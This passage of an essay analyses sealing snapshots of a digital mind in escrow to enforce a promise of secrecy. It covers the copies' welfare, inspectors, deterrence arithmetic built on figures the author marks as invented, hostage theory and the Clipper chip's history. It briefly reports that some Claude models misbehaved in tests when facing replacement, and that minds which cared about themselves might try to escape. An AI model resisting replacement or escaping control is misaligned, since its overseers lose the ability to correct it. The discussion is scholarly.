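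Even sincere consent has limits. Bostrom and Shulman doubt that informed consent reliably protects digital minds, even ones as capable as a human adult, particularly when someone has engineered the consent. *Digital Minds* includes the worry that there would be something tragic about sophisticated minds serving people as willing thralls, however enthusiastically they agreed to it. So the contract should include some terms that neither Mara nor the copy can waive, such as a cap on the hours and a ban on inflicting distress to get answers. An examination room could also let the copy control what she hears and pause herself for as long as she likes, both of which are on the wish list for a digital person's surroundings in Paul Christiano's *Secure homes for digital people*.

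### Reading her without waking her

The arbiter can avoid much of this by never talking to the copy. Reading her stored notes doesn't require running the copy, so it harms only Mara's privacy. Reading her thoughts is less clear-cut, because for a mind like a current language model it means rerunning the model on the old text. If running a mind twice doubles its experience, she may live through part of her life again. That seems mild if she spends ten minutes reading Ben's letters, with no examiner in the room and no idea that anything is wrong, but replaying the worst day of her life would be harder to excuse.

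Mara's host could make even the replay unnecessary by saving her internal state at the time. Bostrom and Shulman would ideally save an AI's full state at every step so that it could be revived later, but they think this would probably cost too much. Saving the state only for Ben's letters would be cheap, but it would miss whatever she wrote to the rival.

Reading a copy is harder to distinguish from running it when the examiner is more powerful. Bostrom and Shulman warn that an advanced AI could create conscious beings inside its own thinking and mistreat them. If an AI predicts Mara's answers by modelling her closely enough, it may be running her, whatever its operators call the procedure.

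### What the arbiter owes her afterwards

If the arbiter never ran the copy, deleting it interrupts nobody's life, and Mara carries on. The exception is if Mara has since been lost and the snapshot is the only way to bring her back. The contract should say who decides whether to delete it in that case.

A copy who has spent two days answering questions has lived two days that nobody else has. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, borrows a comparison from the economist Robin Hanson: to someone who cares about psychological similarity, deleting an emulated person and replacing her with a copy made the night before might seem no worse than waking up with no memory of a night's carousing. The comparison fits Mara's copy fairly well if the examination is short, because the present Mara grew out of the same snapshot and lacks only the copy's experience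 of those two days.

Strictly, though, the copy and Mara are two branches from one past, and neither is the other's future. *Fission, sameness, and survival* contains an argument that Relation R also holds across branches, which would let the copy think of herself as surviving in Mara, but the argument is meant as an objection to Parfit's theory. Philosophers disagree even about the simpler case of a teletransporter that destroys the original. In a 2009 survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of them accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer towards the view that he dies. A copy who holds the second view will be frightened even if it is wrong.

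In the future economy of Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), most emulated people are temporary copies that last no longer than a short task. Shulman expects competition to favour minds who accept their own deletion, because accepting it makes them more productive, while minds who cared about themselves would prefer to escape. Even if most copies in such a world agreed to deletion, that wouldn't prove they lose nothing by it, because their agreement might only reflect which minds people had chosen to copy.

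The arbiter could instead pause the copy and keep the file. Bostrom and Shulman recommend this for today's most advanced AIs, preferably saving each instance's full state when it stops, so that someone could later revive them and improve their lives. They suggest that spending about 0.1% of the running budget on storage might be reasonable. But a pause that never ends is no better for the copy than deletion, and it is worse for Mara, because a thief could steal the file and run it. Bostrom and Shulman liken pirating digital minds to kidnapping.

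Releasing the copy as a second Mara would be the most generous outcome but the least practical. The copy knows Ben's plans, so Ben would have two people to worry about. She remembers Mara's home and savings as her own, and her claim to whatever Mara owned on the day of the snapshot is about as good as Mara's. Mara may not want a twin, and Christiano would let her refuse one. It seems better to keep the examination short, let the copy choose between deletion and a pause, and give Mara a record of the two days if the copy wants her to have it.

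The nearest existing practice is Anthropic's pledge of November 2025 to keep the weights of its released models and of any models it uses heavily in-house from then on. Anthropic also promised to interview each model when retiring it and to record any preferences it has about future models, but did not commit to acting on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement and asked for a standard interview procedure and more support for users attached to particular models. Anthropic's reasons include safety, since some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse, and the welfare of the models, which it calls the most speculative reason.

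In February 2026 Anthropic went further for Claude Opus 3. It kept the model available to paying subscribers after its retirement and began posting essays by it, because the model had asked for somewhere to share its "musings and reflections". Anthropic did not commit to doing this for every future model, since the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. It also conceded that the interviews are an imperfect guide to what a model wants, because the answers can depend on the context and on how far the model trusts the company. An arbiter who asks Mara's copy what should happen to her will have the same difficulty in a less friendly setting.

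The pledge doesn't commit Anthropic to running the weights again or limit what it may do with them in the meantime. Research on old models is one of its reasons for keeping them. Since the pledge covers only weights, an instance that had made someone a promise would still disappear. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, passes on the objection that the pledge lasts only as long as the company does, and thinks it would be practical for the company to commit to having others take over the burden. Mara needs almost the opposite promise, that the custodian will leave her file unread and then destroy it.

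### The other people in the file

Mara also knows things about people who have never heard of Ben. A friend has told her about an illness, and a client about a merger. They haven't agreed to anything, and Mara can't agree for them.

If Mara cut those memories out before the deposit, the file would look doctored, and the fingerprinting chip is there to prevent this kind of editing. A memory also may not sit in one place where someone could cut it. A folder of notes is easy to leave out, but what Mara has learned from years of friendship may affect everything she does. The most serious problem is that the rival is also a third party. If she sold him the plans, a rule that removed third parties' secrets would remove the evidence of the sale. The arbiter could do the cutting after the opening instead, but would have to read the secrets to know what to cut.

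Limiting the questions leaves the file whole. The arbiter may ask whether Mara passed on Ben's plans, to whom and when, but not about the friend. This protects the friend better than it protects the merger, because the merger might be relevant if the client does business with the rival. Secrets can still get out, since the copy may mention that she was upset that week because of her friend's diagnosis, and an examiner who reads her internal state will see whatever is there. As a compromise for secrets in separate notebooks, Mara can seal each client's notebook under its own key, so that the arbiter needs a separate ruling to open one.

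Bostrom and Shulman propose having a digital mind search private computers, which would make limited questions much safer. The inspector would have full access, report whether anything criminal is going on, and then discard its memory of the search. If its source code is public, everyone can check how it works. Mara and Ben could allow it three possible reports: she broke the promise, she kept it, or the file doesn't settle the matter. A choice among three carries at most log₂ 3 bits, about 1.6, far too little to describe a merger. Shulman proposes something similar for enforcing treaties, with joint teams of inspectors who regularly return to an earlier saved state. Their messages would be short and public, so that nobody could hide a code in them.

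Whoever builds the inspector could give it a back door. For AIs that enforce treaties, Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the less skilled party should do the designing and the more skilled party the checking. Ben would then write the inspector, if he is able to, and Mara would examine it. He would also get a verdict without reasons, which he may find hard to accept if it goes against him. He could ask for a fresh inspector to look at the same snapshot, so the custodian should keep the file until the deadline for appeals has passed. The inspector is also another mind that someone wakes, puts to work and resets, although it isn't accused of anything.

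None of this helps the friend if someone steals the file. Mara should at least tell people that she has copies in escrow before they confide in her. Some of them will tell her less, and that is a loss to her even if Ben never complains.

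## When the seal may be broken

Every opening exposes Mara, her friend and her client, and may put a copy of her through an examination. The release condition must therefore make an opening likely enough after a breach that Mara keeps her promise, but unlikely enough otherwise that she will sign. Economists and lawyers have studied similar problems with audits, hostages and other kinds of escrow. Applying their work to Mara is inference, and the numbers below are invented.

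### How an unopened copy can deter

Suppose that selling the plans would bring Mara a gain *g*. Let *p* be the chance that a breach leads to an opening, and *q* the chance that the opened copy then shows her guilt. Let *L* be what she loses if the arbiter finds against her. To keep things simple, all of *L* is money that she pays to Ben. Selling brings her *g* for certain and costs her *pqL* on average, so it doesn't pay when

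*p* × *q* × *L* > *g*.

Suppose *g* is $10,000, *p* is 0.5, *q* is 0.8 and *L* is $40,000. The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.8 × $40,000 = $16,000, which is more than *g*, so Mara keeps quiet. Ben has nothing to complain about, and the custodian deletes the unread file after five years.

The weak point is usually *p*, because Ben has to notice the leak before he can complain. If the rival uses the plans discreetly and *p* falls to 0.2, the expected loss is only 6.4 and Mara gains by selling. Ben could make up for this by asking for an *L* above 62.5, but Mara may not have that much to lose.

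Whether the escrow deters Mara depends on the numbers she believes. If she trusts herself to hide the traces and puts *q* at 0.4, her expected loss is 8 and the escrow doesn't deter her. This is a weakness, because the people most confident that they can hide things are the ones Ben should worry about. A cautious Mara, though, would allow for better detection tools in five years' time.

Computer scientists have used the same idea of an official who acts only when something goes wrong. *Optimistic Fair Exchange of Digital Signatures* (Asokan, Shoup and Waidner, 1997) describes a way for two people to swap signatures over the internet so that either both get the other's signature or neither does. The method is called "optimistic" because a trusted third party steps in only if someone cheats or drops out. In a common version, Alice gives Bob a partial signature that he can check but can't use.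 Once he does his part, she sends the full signature. If she doesn't, Bob gives the third party the partial signature and proof that he did his part, and the third party converts the partial signature into a full one.

That third party repairs the damage by following a fixed procedure. Mara's arbiter has a harder job, because it must judge whether Ben's complaint justifies breaking the seal.

### What an honest Mara pays

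An honest Mara gets no benefit from *g*, so the inequality above says nothing about whether she should sign. She cares about *B*, what the deal with Ben is worth to her, and about three things that could go wrong. Ben might complain although she has done nothing, with chance *d*. The file might leak, with chance *l*, which grows with every year that the custodian holds it. Either way she suffers the harm of exposure, *V*. And if the arbiter does open the file, there is a chance *f* of a false finding, which costs her *L*. Signing is worth it when

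*B* > (*d* + *l*) × *V* + *d* × *f* × *L*.

Suppose that *B* is 8, *d* is 0.02, *l* is 0.01, *f* is 0.05 and *L* is still 40. If *V*, her loss from exposure, is 100, her expected loss is 3 from exposure plus 0.04 from a false finding, or 3.04 in total, so she signs. If *V* is 300, the total is 9.04 and she refuses. She breaks even when *V* is about 265.

Almost all of the cost comes from exposure rather than the risk of a wrong verdict. An honest Mara should therefore bargain harder over who sees the file, and how often, than over the accuracy of the arbiter's tests, at least while disputes are rare. The sums also show that refusing to sign isn't evidence of guilt. Mara might refuse because she knows the medical histories of two hundred patients, even if she has no intention of selling anything.

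### Suspicion or proof

Some release conditions need almost no judgement. In a software escrow, a developer who writes a program for one business deposits the source code (the text programmers can read and change) with an agent. The agent gives it to the business if the developer goes bankrupt or another event on an agreed list happens. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) treats this as one kind of "information escrow" and observes that the working examples tend to leave the agent as little discretion as possible.

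An agent can work without discretion when the event is as public as a bankruptcy. If the list of release events also included a failure to maintain the program properly, the developer would say that she had maintained it, the customer would disagree, and the agent would have to judge between them or send them to somebody who could. Opening the escrow may not help much, either. Walter Denson titled a 2002 article on these escrows *The Source Code Escrow: A Worthwhile or Worthless Investment?*, and one worry is that a customer who gets the code still needs programmers who can understand it.

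Mara's promise to keep a secret is hard to check because, unlike a bankruptcy, keeping a secret leaves no record. If Ben can prove the breach from outside, say with the rival's emails and a payment to Mara, he can win without her snapshot, which adds only some detail about what she intended. If he can't prove it, the arbiter has to open the seal on suspicion, which can fall on honest people too.

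With the numbers above, *p* must be above 0.31 to deter a breach, and *d* must be below about 0.017 for a Mara with a *V* of 300 to sign. The release condition must therefore open the file about nineteen times as often when she is guilty as when she is innocent. Meeting such a condition is already strong evidence of guilt. If one depositor in twenty breaks a promise like this, Mara is about as likely to be guilty as not by the time the arbiter has agreed to open the file.

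At that point the copy is still useful. It shows guilt 80% of the time if Mara is guilty and 5% of the time if she is innocent, so a finding against her raises the chance of guilt from about 50% to about 94%. With a *V* of 100, she would accept a looser condition, under which the copy is opened only four or five times as often for the guilty as for the innocent. The chance of guilt would then be about 19% before the opening and 79% after a finding against her. That is a large change, but many arbiters wouldn't want to take 40,000 dollars from someone on a 79% chance.

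The snapshot is worth having when Ben's outside evidence is neither very weak nor very strong. If the evidence is very weak, too many innocent people have their snapshots opened, and if it is very strong, nobody needs to open one.

### Checking before the fact

Ben could try to avoid the dilemma by checking Mara before he gives her the plans, since a secret that has reached the rival can't be recalled. *Fairness in Electronic Commerce* (Asokan, 1998) draws a similar distinction. An exchange has strong fairness if neither side can be cheated during it, and weak fairness if a cheated side only gathers enough evidence to put things right later in a dispute. Asokan shows how to guarantee strong fairness for items that the third party can produce or replace. Nobody can replace a secret, so a sealed snapshot offers Ben weak fairness at best, and only in the form of money.

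A check at signing would also miss a Mara who changed her mind in the third year.

Game theorists have studied a stronger form of checking, in which computer programs read each other's source code before they act. Their standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each of two players does better by cheating whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. Programs that can read each other can solve it, because each can cooperate on the condition that the other will, but they may also fail to. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves that every stable outcome of the original game in which the players don't randomise stays stable however much of each other's code the players can see. If the other program takes the same action whatever it reads, your code can't influence it, so your best reply is the same as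 it was when neither of you could read anything. Mutual cheating is therefore still stable if both programs ignore what they read.

Reading Mara's mind therefore wouldn't secure cooperation unless Ben's behaviour depended on what he read, and Mara's depended on knowing that it did. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, add private information to games of this kind. Their players can make disclosing what they know conditional on suitable commitments from the other side. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, under certain conditions, such players can reach efficient outcomes without a mediator.

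If Mara and Ben could do this, they wouldn't need a custodian or an arbiter. But *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that DiGiovanni and Clifton's mechanism requires agents to reveal their models' source code, which may be impractical. For Mara, it would also defeat the purpose of the sealed deposit, which is to let her avoid revealing her code. And if Ben is human, she can't read his code.

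According to the same paper, no one-sided commitment leads both players to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Mara's deposit binds only her, so Ben could take her help and refuse to pay. He should therefore put his fee into an ordinary escrow on the day she makes her first deposit.

### Outside evidence first

The simplest middle ground is to require some outside evidence before anyone opens the snapshot, and to say in the contract that the evidence must show a leak happened, but not who was responsible. Ben could prepare by giving each person who sees the plans a version with a few harmless details that appear in no other version, such as an odd supplier or a price ending in 37 cents. If Mara's details turn up in the rival's product, the leak came from her version. She might have sold it, been careless or been robbed, and the snapshot can help tell which.

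Ben may not be the only person with a grievance, and other complaints could count as evidence too. Ayres and Unkovic propose an "allegation escrow", mainly for sexual harassment at universities. A victim who is afraid to be the first to complain gives her complaint to an agent, who passes it on only after receiving at least one more about the same person. People who deposit complaints don't know whether there are others, so if two complaints match in their details, neither person can have copied the other unless they colluded.

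Mara probably makes promises to several clients. If each could deposit a sealed complaint, and two complaints opened the seal, a run of leaks would count for more than any single one. But many complaints would never reach the threshold. In Ayres and Unkovic's simulation of students' harassment complaints against professors, about three-quarters of the escrowed complaints were never released. Professors who had harassed four students had a 40.7% chance of being investigated with the escrow and 34.4% without it. For professors who had harassed only one student, the escrow lowered the chance from 10% to 9.5%, because some victims who would have complained openly used it instead. Ayres and Unkovic based their inputs on informal answers from professors and students, so the direction of the effects is more reliable than the numbers. They would also let victims complain directly at any time. Ben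 needs the same right, because otherwise Mara could safely sell one client's plans.

### A bond behind the complaint

Ben risks little by making a careless or spiteful complaint, but it could seriously harm Mara. The contract could require him to put up a bond, which he forfeits if the copy doesn't show guilt.

With a bond of 10 and the earlier numbers, Ben should complain only if he thinks there is at least a one-in-five chance that Mara is guilty. At exactly one in five, the chance of a finding against her is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.2, so he expects to win 0.2 × 40 = 8 and forfeit 0.8 × 10 = 8. If he thinks the chance that she is guilty is only 2%, he expects to win 2.6 and forfeit 9.35, so he should not complain.

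A bond of 10 filters complaints quite well, but it covers only a tenth of the 100 that an innocent Mara loses by being exposed. If Ben had to post the full 100, he would complain only when he was about 89% sure. He would hardly ever be that sure about a hidden breach, and Mara would know it. So the bond should be large enough to discourage speculative complaints, while other terms reduce the harm of exposure. If Ben is too poor to post a bond, an insurer could post it after reviewing his evidence.

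The forfeited money should probably not go to Mara. If she has little to hide, she might look guilty on purpose so that Ben complains and she collects the money.

### A missed deposit

Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979) works out which events should trigger an audit when audits are expensive. In its model, a person has an uncertain income that only she can see, and an investor can learn it only through a costly audit. If her payment depended on unaudited income, she would have a reason to understate it, so she must pay the same fixed sum whenever there is no audit. Under Townsend's assumptions, the best contract is an ordinary loan, in which she is audited only when her income is so low that she defaults.

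A default is a useful trigger because both sides can see it. The other side can't see whether Mara has kept silent, but both can see whether she has made her quarterly deposits. If she misses one, the contract could let the arbiter open the last copy before the gap and the first one after it, or go further and treat the missed deposit as an admission.

A missed deposit should not be treated as an admission. If an honest Mara has a 1% chance of missing any one deposit through a power cut or a fault at the custodian's end, she has a 19% chance of missing at least one of twenty-one. If each contract with a miss ended in a finding, she would lose 7.6 on average, nearly everything the deal is worth to her. Suppose instead that she gets a few days' grace to make a replacement deposit, and that this second attempt also fails 1% of the time, independently of the first. The chance of missing both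 at some point in the five years is then about 0.2%. The arbiter should still treat a late deposit with more suspicion than the others, since she has had a few extra days to tidy up.

A related difficulty affects people who never sign. In some markets, once everybody can show hard evidence, anyone who doesn't show it looks bad. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies games in which one party holds such evidence, may choose whether to disclose it, and would sometimes rather keep the other party uninformed. In some equilibria, the party with the evidence ends up worse off than if she had been unable to disclose anything. If sealed snapshots became common and Mara refused to deposit one, Ben might assume that she has something to hide. The inequality for the honest party suggests that he would often be wrong, but no clause in a contract she hasn't signed can stop him from making that assumption.

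### Opening by lot

Townsend also shows that auditing every low claim can be wasteful, because an honest person who has a bad year always bears the cost. If a random device that both sides trust chooses which low claims to audit, she pays less on average, and lying is still deterred as long as the penalty for being caught is heavy. Townsend gives bank inspections and tax audits as real examples of partly random checks.

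The arbiter could do the same after a complaint that meets the release condition. Suppose the arbiter opens the seal for only 65% of such complaints, chosen by lot. The chance that a breach leads to an opening falls from 0.5 to 0.325, and the expected loss from 16 to 10.4, which is still just above the gain of 10. For an honest Mara, the chance of an opening falls from 0.02 to 0.013. If exposure would cost her 300, her expected cost drops from 9.04 to about 6.93, which is enough for her to sign a contract she would otherwise have refused.

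The contract should allow only one draw per leak, so that Ben can't keep complaining until he wins. It should also keep either side from rigging the draw. Mara and Ben could each give the other the fingerprint of a secret random number, then reveal both numbers and use the sum to decide the result.

Pushing this further, with a huge penalty and a tiny chance of opening, would sometimes punish an innocent copy's owner, because Mara's arbiter makes mistakes. It can work well in Townsend's model, where an audit always reveals the truth and so never punishes an honest person.

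### Opening a little at a time

The arbiter could also start with the least intrusive evidence. The order might be server logs, then Mara's notes about Ben, then the rest of one quarter's copy, and only then a running copy. Suppose reading the notes means a loss of 30 to her, and only one dispute in four goes on to the whole mind, at a loss of 300. If Mara is honest, her expected loss, including the leak risk and false findings, is about 5.14 rather than 9.04.

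But a guilty Mara will learn the order of the stages. If the arbiter stops whenever the notes are clean, she will plot in her head and write nothing down. If this cuts *q* to 0.4, her expected loss falls to 8 and selling is profitable again. The arbiter would have to continue to the next stage in some randomly chosen cases, even when the notes look innocent.

The most promising option is the inspector that gives one of three answers and then forgets what it read. When they sign, Mara and Ben could agree on a single question for it, such as whether she passed any of the plans to anyone outside his firm. Suppose she would lose 10 from such an opening and still lose 300 if the file were stolen. Her expected loss is then about 3.24, and she could accept a 40% chance that the file would be opened even though she was innocent.

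The lowest chance of opening that deters a breach is about 31%. The inspector could therefore open the file in about a third of all contracts, chosen at random the way a tax office picks random audits, even if Ben suspected nothing. The release condition would no longer have to separate the guilty from the innocent, so the trigger dilemma would disappear.

False findings would matter much more if the arbiter opened files at random. If one depositor in twenty breaks a promise, 0.05 × 0.8 = 4% of openings would produce a correct finding of guilt and 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75% a false one. More than half of the people found guilty would be innocent. If the checks deterred everybody from breaking promises, everyone found guilty would be innocent. Checking without suspicion needs a much more accurate reading of minds than the invented figures assume. Until that is possible, a positive answer should lead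 only to a closer look at the outside evidence.

### Evidence or punishment

So far, opening the copy has been a way to find out what happened, but it could also serve as the punishment. With a *V* of 100 and a *p* of 0.5, a guilty Mara expects to lose 50 from exposure alone, compared with 16 from the finding. That would be enough to deter her even if the copy proved nothing, which would make the snapshot a hostage.

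Some escrows hold material whose release punishes the person who deposited it. Ayres and Unkovic describe a Denver addiction clinic, reported by the economist Thomas Schelling, where a patient could leave a letter incriminating himself in the clinic's safe. A doctor might confess to the state medical board that he used cocaine and deserved to lose his licence. The clinic tested him at random times and posted the letter if he failed. The test showed whether he had broken his promise, and the letter served only to hurt him. In a 2006 television experiment by the economist Barry Nalebuff, five people handed over unflattering photographs of themselves in swimwear, to be broadcast if they didn't lose fifteen pounds in two months. One man doubted that his own picture would embarrass him enough, so he added one of his wife. Opening Mara's snapshot would similarly expose her friend, though nobody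 would have chosen that.

The economist Oliver Williamson set out the theory of hostages in trade in 1983. As Parisi (2017) explains it, a hostage should be worth a lot to the person who gives it and little or nothing to the person who holds it, whereas ordinary collateral has much the same value to both. Williamson's illustration is a king under siege who must hand over one of his daughters and gives the uglier one, because the enemy is less likely to run off with her. Employers who promise a payment on dismissal face a milder version of the same problem, since an employee may find a way to get dismissed if the payment is too generous.

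The economist David Friedman, in *The Hostage Problem*, makes the same point with the example of a rice sale. If the buyer pays a deposit, the seller gains a motive to break the deal and keep the money. If the buyer leaves his eldest son as a guest instead, the seller gains nothing by keeping the boy.

By this standard, Mara's snapshot is a bad hostage. Ben could learn her other clients' secrets from it, or run the copy and put her to work, so he would gain from a breach, whether real or invented. That is another reason to give him only a finding.

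Ben can still profit from the threat. If the opening were certain, an innocent Mara with a *V* of 100 and a 5% chance of a false finding would pay up to 102 to stop it, more than twelve times what the deal was worth to her. Any harm that falls on the innocent as well as the guilty can be used to extort money from both in this way. This is also a reason to be wary of a settlement stage before the opening. Ayres and Unkovic describe escrows in which two parties deposit secret offers and the agent announces a deal only if the offers overlap. That can save trouble in an ordinary money claim, but here it might make a ransom easier to collect.

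The threat's effect depends on whether Ben would carry it out. The notes on *Williamson (1983)* collected in *Williamson (1983)* (2016) discuss the objection that the holder will execute the hostages if doing so is in his interest at the time and return them if it isn't. Friedman's example is King Stephen of England, who besieged Newbury Castle in the twelfth century. Its lord, John Marshal, promised to surrender if no relief arrived within three days, and gave Stephen his young son William as a guarantee. John used the time to bring in supplies and troops, and told the king that he could make more sons. By then killing the boy would have gained Stephen nothing, and he couldn't bring himself to do it.

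The bond puts a blackmailing Ben in Stephen's position. If he thinks there is only a 2% chance that Mara is guilty, pressing the complaint loses him 6.75 on average, so she can refuse to pay unless he is spiteful enough to press it anyway. An honest Ben with good evidence isn't in that position, because a finding pays him 40.

Mara should also have the right to request an opening herself. If Ben's suspicions are spreading and driving away her clients, she may prefer to be examined if she is innocent, but would rather keep the file shut if she is guilty. Someone who has given a hostage would never ask for this, because the harm is the same whatever the file contains. Ayres and Unkovic discuss friends who exchange incriminating secrets to guarantee each other's silence, and remark that people without sins may have nothing to offer. But when the file serves as evidence, the less Mara has to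 hide, the less an opening harms her and the more easily she can promise one.

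## The Clipper chip and the case against key escrow

Mara and Ben's bargain depends on the seal opening after a justified complaint and staying shut otherwise. The US government spent much of the 1990s trying to build an escrow system with that property for telephone calls. The attempt failed, but engineers debated it publicly, so it is fairly clear which parts were sound.

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that fitted between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls. Officials feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed a system with a way for police to decrypt calls. AT&T withdrew its original device and in 1993 announced one with the new Clipper chip, and the government promised to buy a good number of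 them at over $1,000 each. The government offered other manufacturers easier export for products with key escrow. US law treated encryption as a munition, so nobody could export a strong product without a special licence.

### Inside the system

*Key Escrowing Today*, a September 1994 paper by Dorothy Denning and Miles Smid, described how the system worked. Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, had been one of its outside reviewers, and Smid managed the escrow programme at NIST.

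Each chip contained Skipjack, a cipher the NSA had designed with 80-bit keys. It also held a 32-bit serial number, a unit key that no other chip had, and a family key that all the chips shared. The NSA kept Skipjack secret so that nobody could build it into a product without the escrow feature. The government let a few outside experts examine the cipher in place of public scrutiny, and they reported no significant risk that it had a backdoor.

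The two escrow agents were NIST and a division of the Treasury. Officers from both watched a contractor program the chips in a secure room. If one officer stepped out, everybody had to leave, and it took both officers to reopen the door. Each agent brought random numbers from its own office, and a computer mixed them to produce the unit keys. The computer then split each unit key into two components using exclusive-or, an operation that compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. If one component is 1010 and the other is 0110, the key is 1100. Someone who has only the 1010 learns nothing about the key, because every four-bit key is still possible. The officers took the components back to their agencies on floppy disks, in encrypted form, and locked them in safes that only two people together could open.

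At the start of a call, the two telephones agreed on a session key for that conversation. Each chip then sent the other a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field. The block held the chip's 32-bit serial number, a 16-bit checksum that let the receiver detect tampering, and the 80-bit session key, encrypted with the chip's unit key. The chip encrypted the whole block with the family key. The receiving chip would not decrypt the call until it had a valid block.

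Suppose police with a court order tapped a line and found that the calls were encrypted. They passed the signal through a special computer, which removed the outer layer with the family key and displayed the chip's serial number. They then sent both escrow agents a certificate stating the wiretap's legal authority and duration, and the serial numbers of the chip and the computer. A government lawyer had to confirm the wiretap. Two officers from each agent then carried disks to the site, checked that the computer was the right one and loaded the key components. The computer rebuilt the unit key and used it to unlock the session key of each call. One person's unit key was enough to decrypt both sides of a conversation, including calls the police had taped while they waited.

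When the court order expired, the police had to erase the unit key from the computer and confirm the erasure to both escrow agents. If the agents received no confirmation, they would alert the Justice Department, which was also to audit the logs. The agents had not released any keys when Denning and Smid wrote.

Mara and Ben could copy much of this. The escrow officers held the keys, only the police had the computer needed to use them, and the certificate tied each release to one machine. The weak point was erasing the unit key after an investigation. That key also opened all the chip's other calls, so the user's privacy depended on somebody deleting it, and a message confirming the deletion can't prove that nobody copied it first. *A Taxonomy for Key Escrow Encryption Systems* (Denning and Branstad, 1996) lists an alternative in which the agents release a key that works only for a particular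 period. Mara's separate key for each snapshot has the same effect.

### Three hundred objections

NIST estimated that the escrow system would cost about $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run, or about $94 million over a period as long as Mara's contract. The agency received 320 comments on the draft standard, 276 of them from individuals. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, had collected 225 of the comments by email. Nearly all the individuals and companies opposed the standard.

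About two hundred people wanted a guarantee that the government wouldn't ban other kinds of encryption. NIST replied that the standard was voluntary and that the administration had said it would propose no such law. The fear had some basis, because a classified 1992 FBI report had argued for banning encryption that the police couldn't read. Almost as many people objected to the secret cipher, and some said that the government couldn't be trusted to hold the keys. NIST answered that the technical benefits of the standard didn't depend on who the escrow agents were. That is true of the cipher's strength, but a depositor also has to worry about who can open the file, which depends above all on who the agents are.

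When asked how well the Clipper chip could withstand someone taking it apart to learn its secrets, NIST cited estimates that it could resist specialised laboratories spending $1 million to $4 million for one to four years. These estimates matter for the tamper-resistant chip that would fingerprint Mara's snapshots, because her contract lasts five years and a rival might think her clients' secrets worth $4 million.

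### Sixteen bits

Most of the early objections were political or could not be settled without secret information. Blaze looked for one he could test on the hardware. He asked what would stop someone from using Skipjack, if it was a strong cipher, without giving the police a valid access field. The NSA had lent him samples of a newer device, a plug-in card for encrypting email and files, and had agreed that he could publish his results.

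The card rejected any access field with even one bit changed, as well as genuine fields that belonged to an earlier session key. But the receiving chip had no copy of the sender's unit key, so it couldn't unlock the session key inside the field to check it. It could check only the 16-bit checksum, which has just 65,536 possible values. A cheat could therefore try random 128-bit strings on his own card until one passed, which would take about 65,000 tries on average. The other person's chip would accept that string, and the two could communicate under Skipjack as usual. If the police decrypted the field, they would find a meaningless serial number and no usable key.

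Denning and Smid estimated that this search takes about 42 minutes, at some 26 tries a second. The draft of Blaze's paper gave 28 minutes, according to NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, released in June 1994. Someone leaked the draft to the *New York Times*, which reported it at the top of its front page.

The government's defenders replied that nobody would wait 42 minutes to start a telephone call, and that AT&T's telephone device had no outside connection through which to test the strings. They also said the finished cards would count bad fields and could lock up after too many. NIST added that the trick didn't help anyone eavesdrop, and that people who wanted to avoid the police had easier options, such as encrypting a message with something else first. It also said the designers had known that a user could nullify the access feature and had accepted this because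 nullifying it would take substantial time and trouble.

These answers are fair for telephone calls, but the same delay would matter little for email. Denning and Branstad later explained the danger to an escrow system by distinguishing rogue devices that work only with other rogues from those that also work with honest devices. Blaze had found a way to build the second kind. Two criminals who both cheat could have used another cipher anyway, but a device of the second kind lets one person evade escrow without the other's cooperation.

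Mara makes a deposit every ninety days, so she would have even more time than an email user, and a test that takes 42 minutes to defeat would not stop her. A 32-bit checksum would have stopped Blaze, since beating it at the same speed would have taken a little over five years. But a longer checksum would still only have shown that the field was intact, and the receiver needed to know whether the session key inside it was the real one.

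Mara's custodian has the same difficulty, because the seal is meant to stop it from reading what it holds. Denning and Branstad mention methods that check a deposit without opening it. In verifiable secret sharing, each key holder can confirm that their share is a valid piece of the key without learning the key. Without that check, Mara could hand out random numbers, and nobody would find out until the arbiter tried to use them. Some systems encrypt the session key with the escrow agent's public key. Since anyone may know that key, the receiver can repeat the encryption and compare the result with what arrived.

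Neither method shows that the file is a true copy of Mara; the fingerprinting chip is meant to do that. On the day of the deposit, though, the two methods together would let Ben test most of what he will rely on later. He could also ask for a rehearsal, an idea inferred from Blaze's finding and not a published method. A sealed machine would collect the shares that day, rebuild the key, decrypt the snapshot, recompute its fingerprint, report only "match" or "no match", and wipe itself. Mara would have reason to dislike this, because the key and the decrypted file would be in the same machine for a few minutes. She might accept it on signing day and for one or two later snapshots chosen at random.

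### Why the policy died

Some historians partly credit Blaze's paper with ending key escrow. Blaze himself thinks it may have sped things up but that the policy would have failed anyway. The growing store of keys would have been a tempting target, and Clipper required special hardware just as software was becoming able to encrypt for almost nothing. Only AT&T ever released a full product based on Clipper.

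For *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin interviewed eleven people involved, including officials, NSA staff, campaigners and executives, and compared four explanations. One was growing public knowledge of cryptography, especially through the free program Pretty Good Privacy (PGP). Denning said that PGP was far too hard for ordinary people to use and had no effect on the policy. Another was a series of lawsuits. In 1996 a federal judge in California ruled that source code is speech, which threatened the export rules on which the policy depended, but the co-chair of the White House's encryption committee said that briefings for senior officials had never mentioned the cases as relevant. A third was deadlock in Congress, where bills for and against encryption controls failed one after another.

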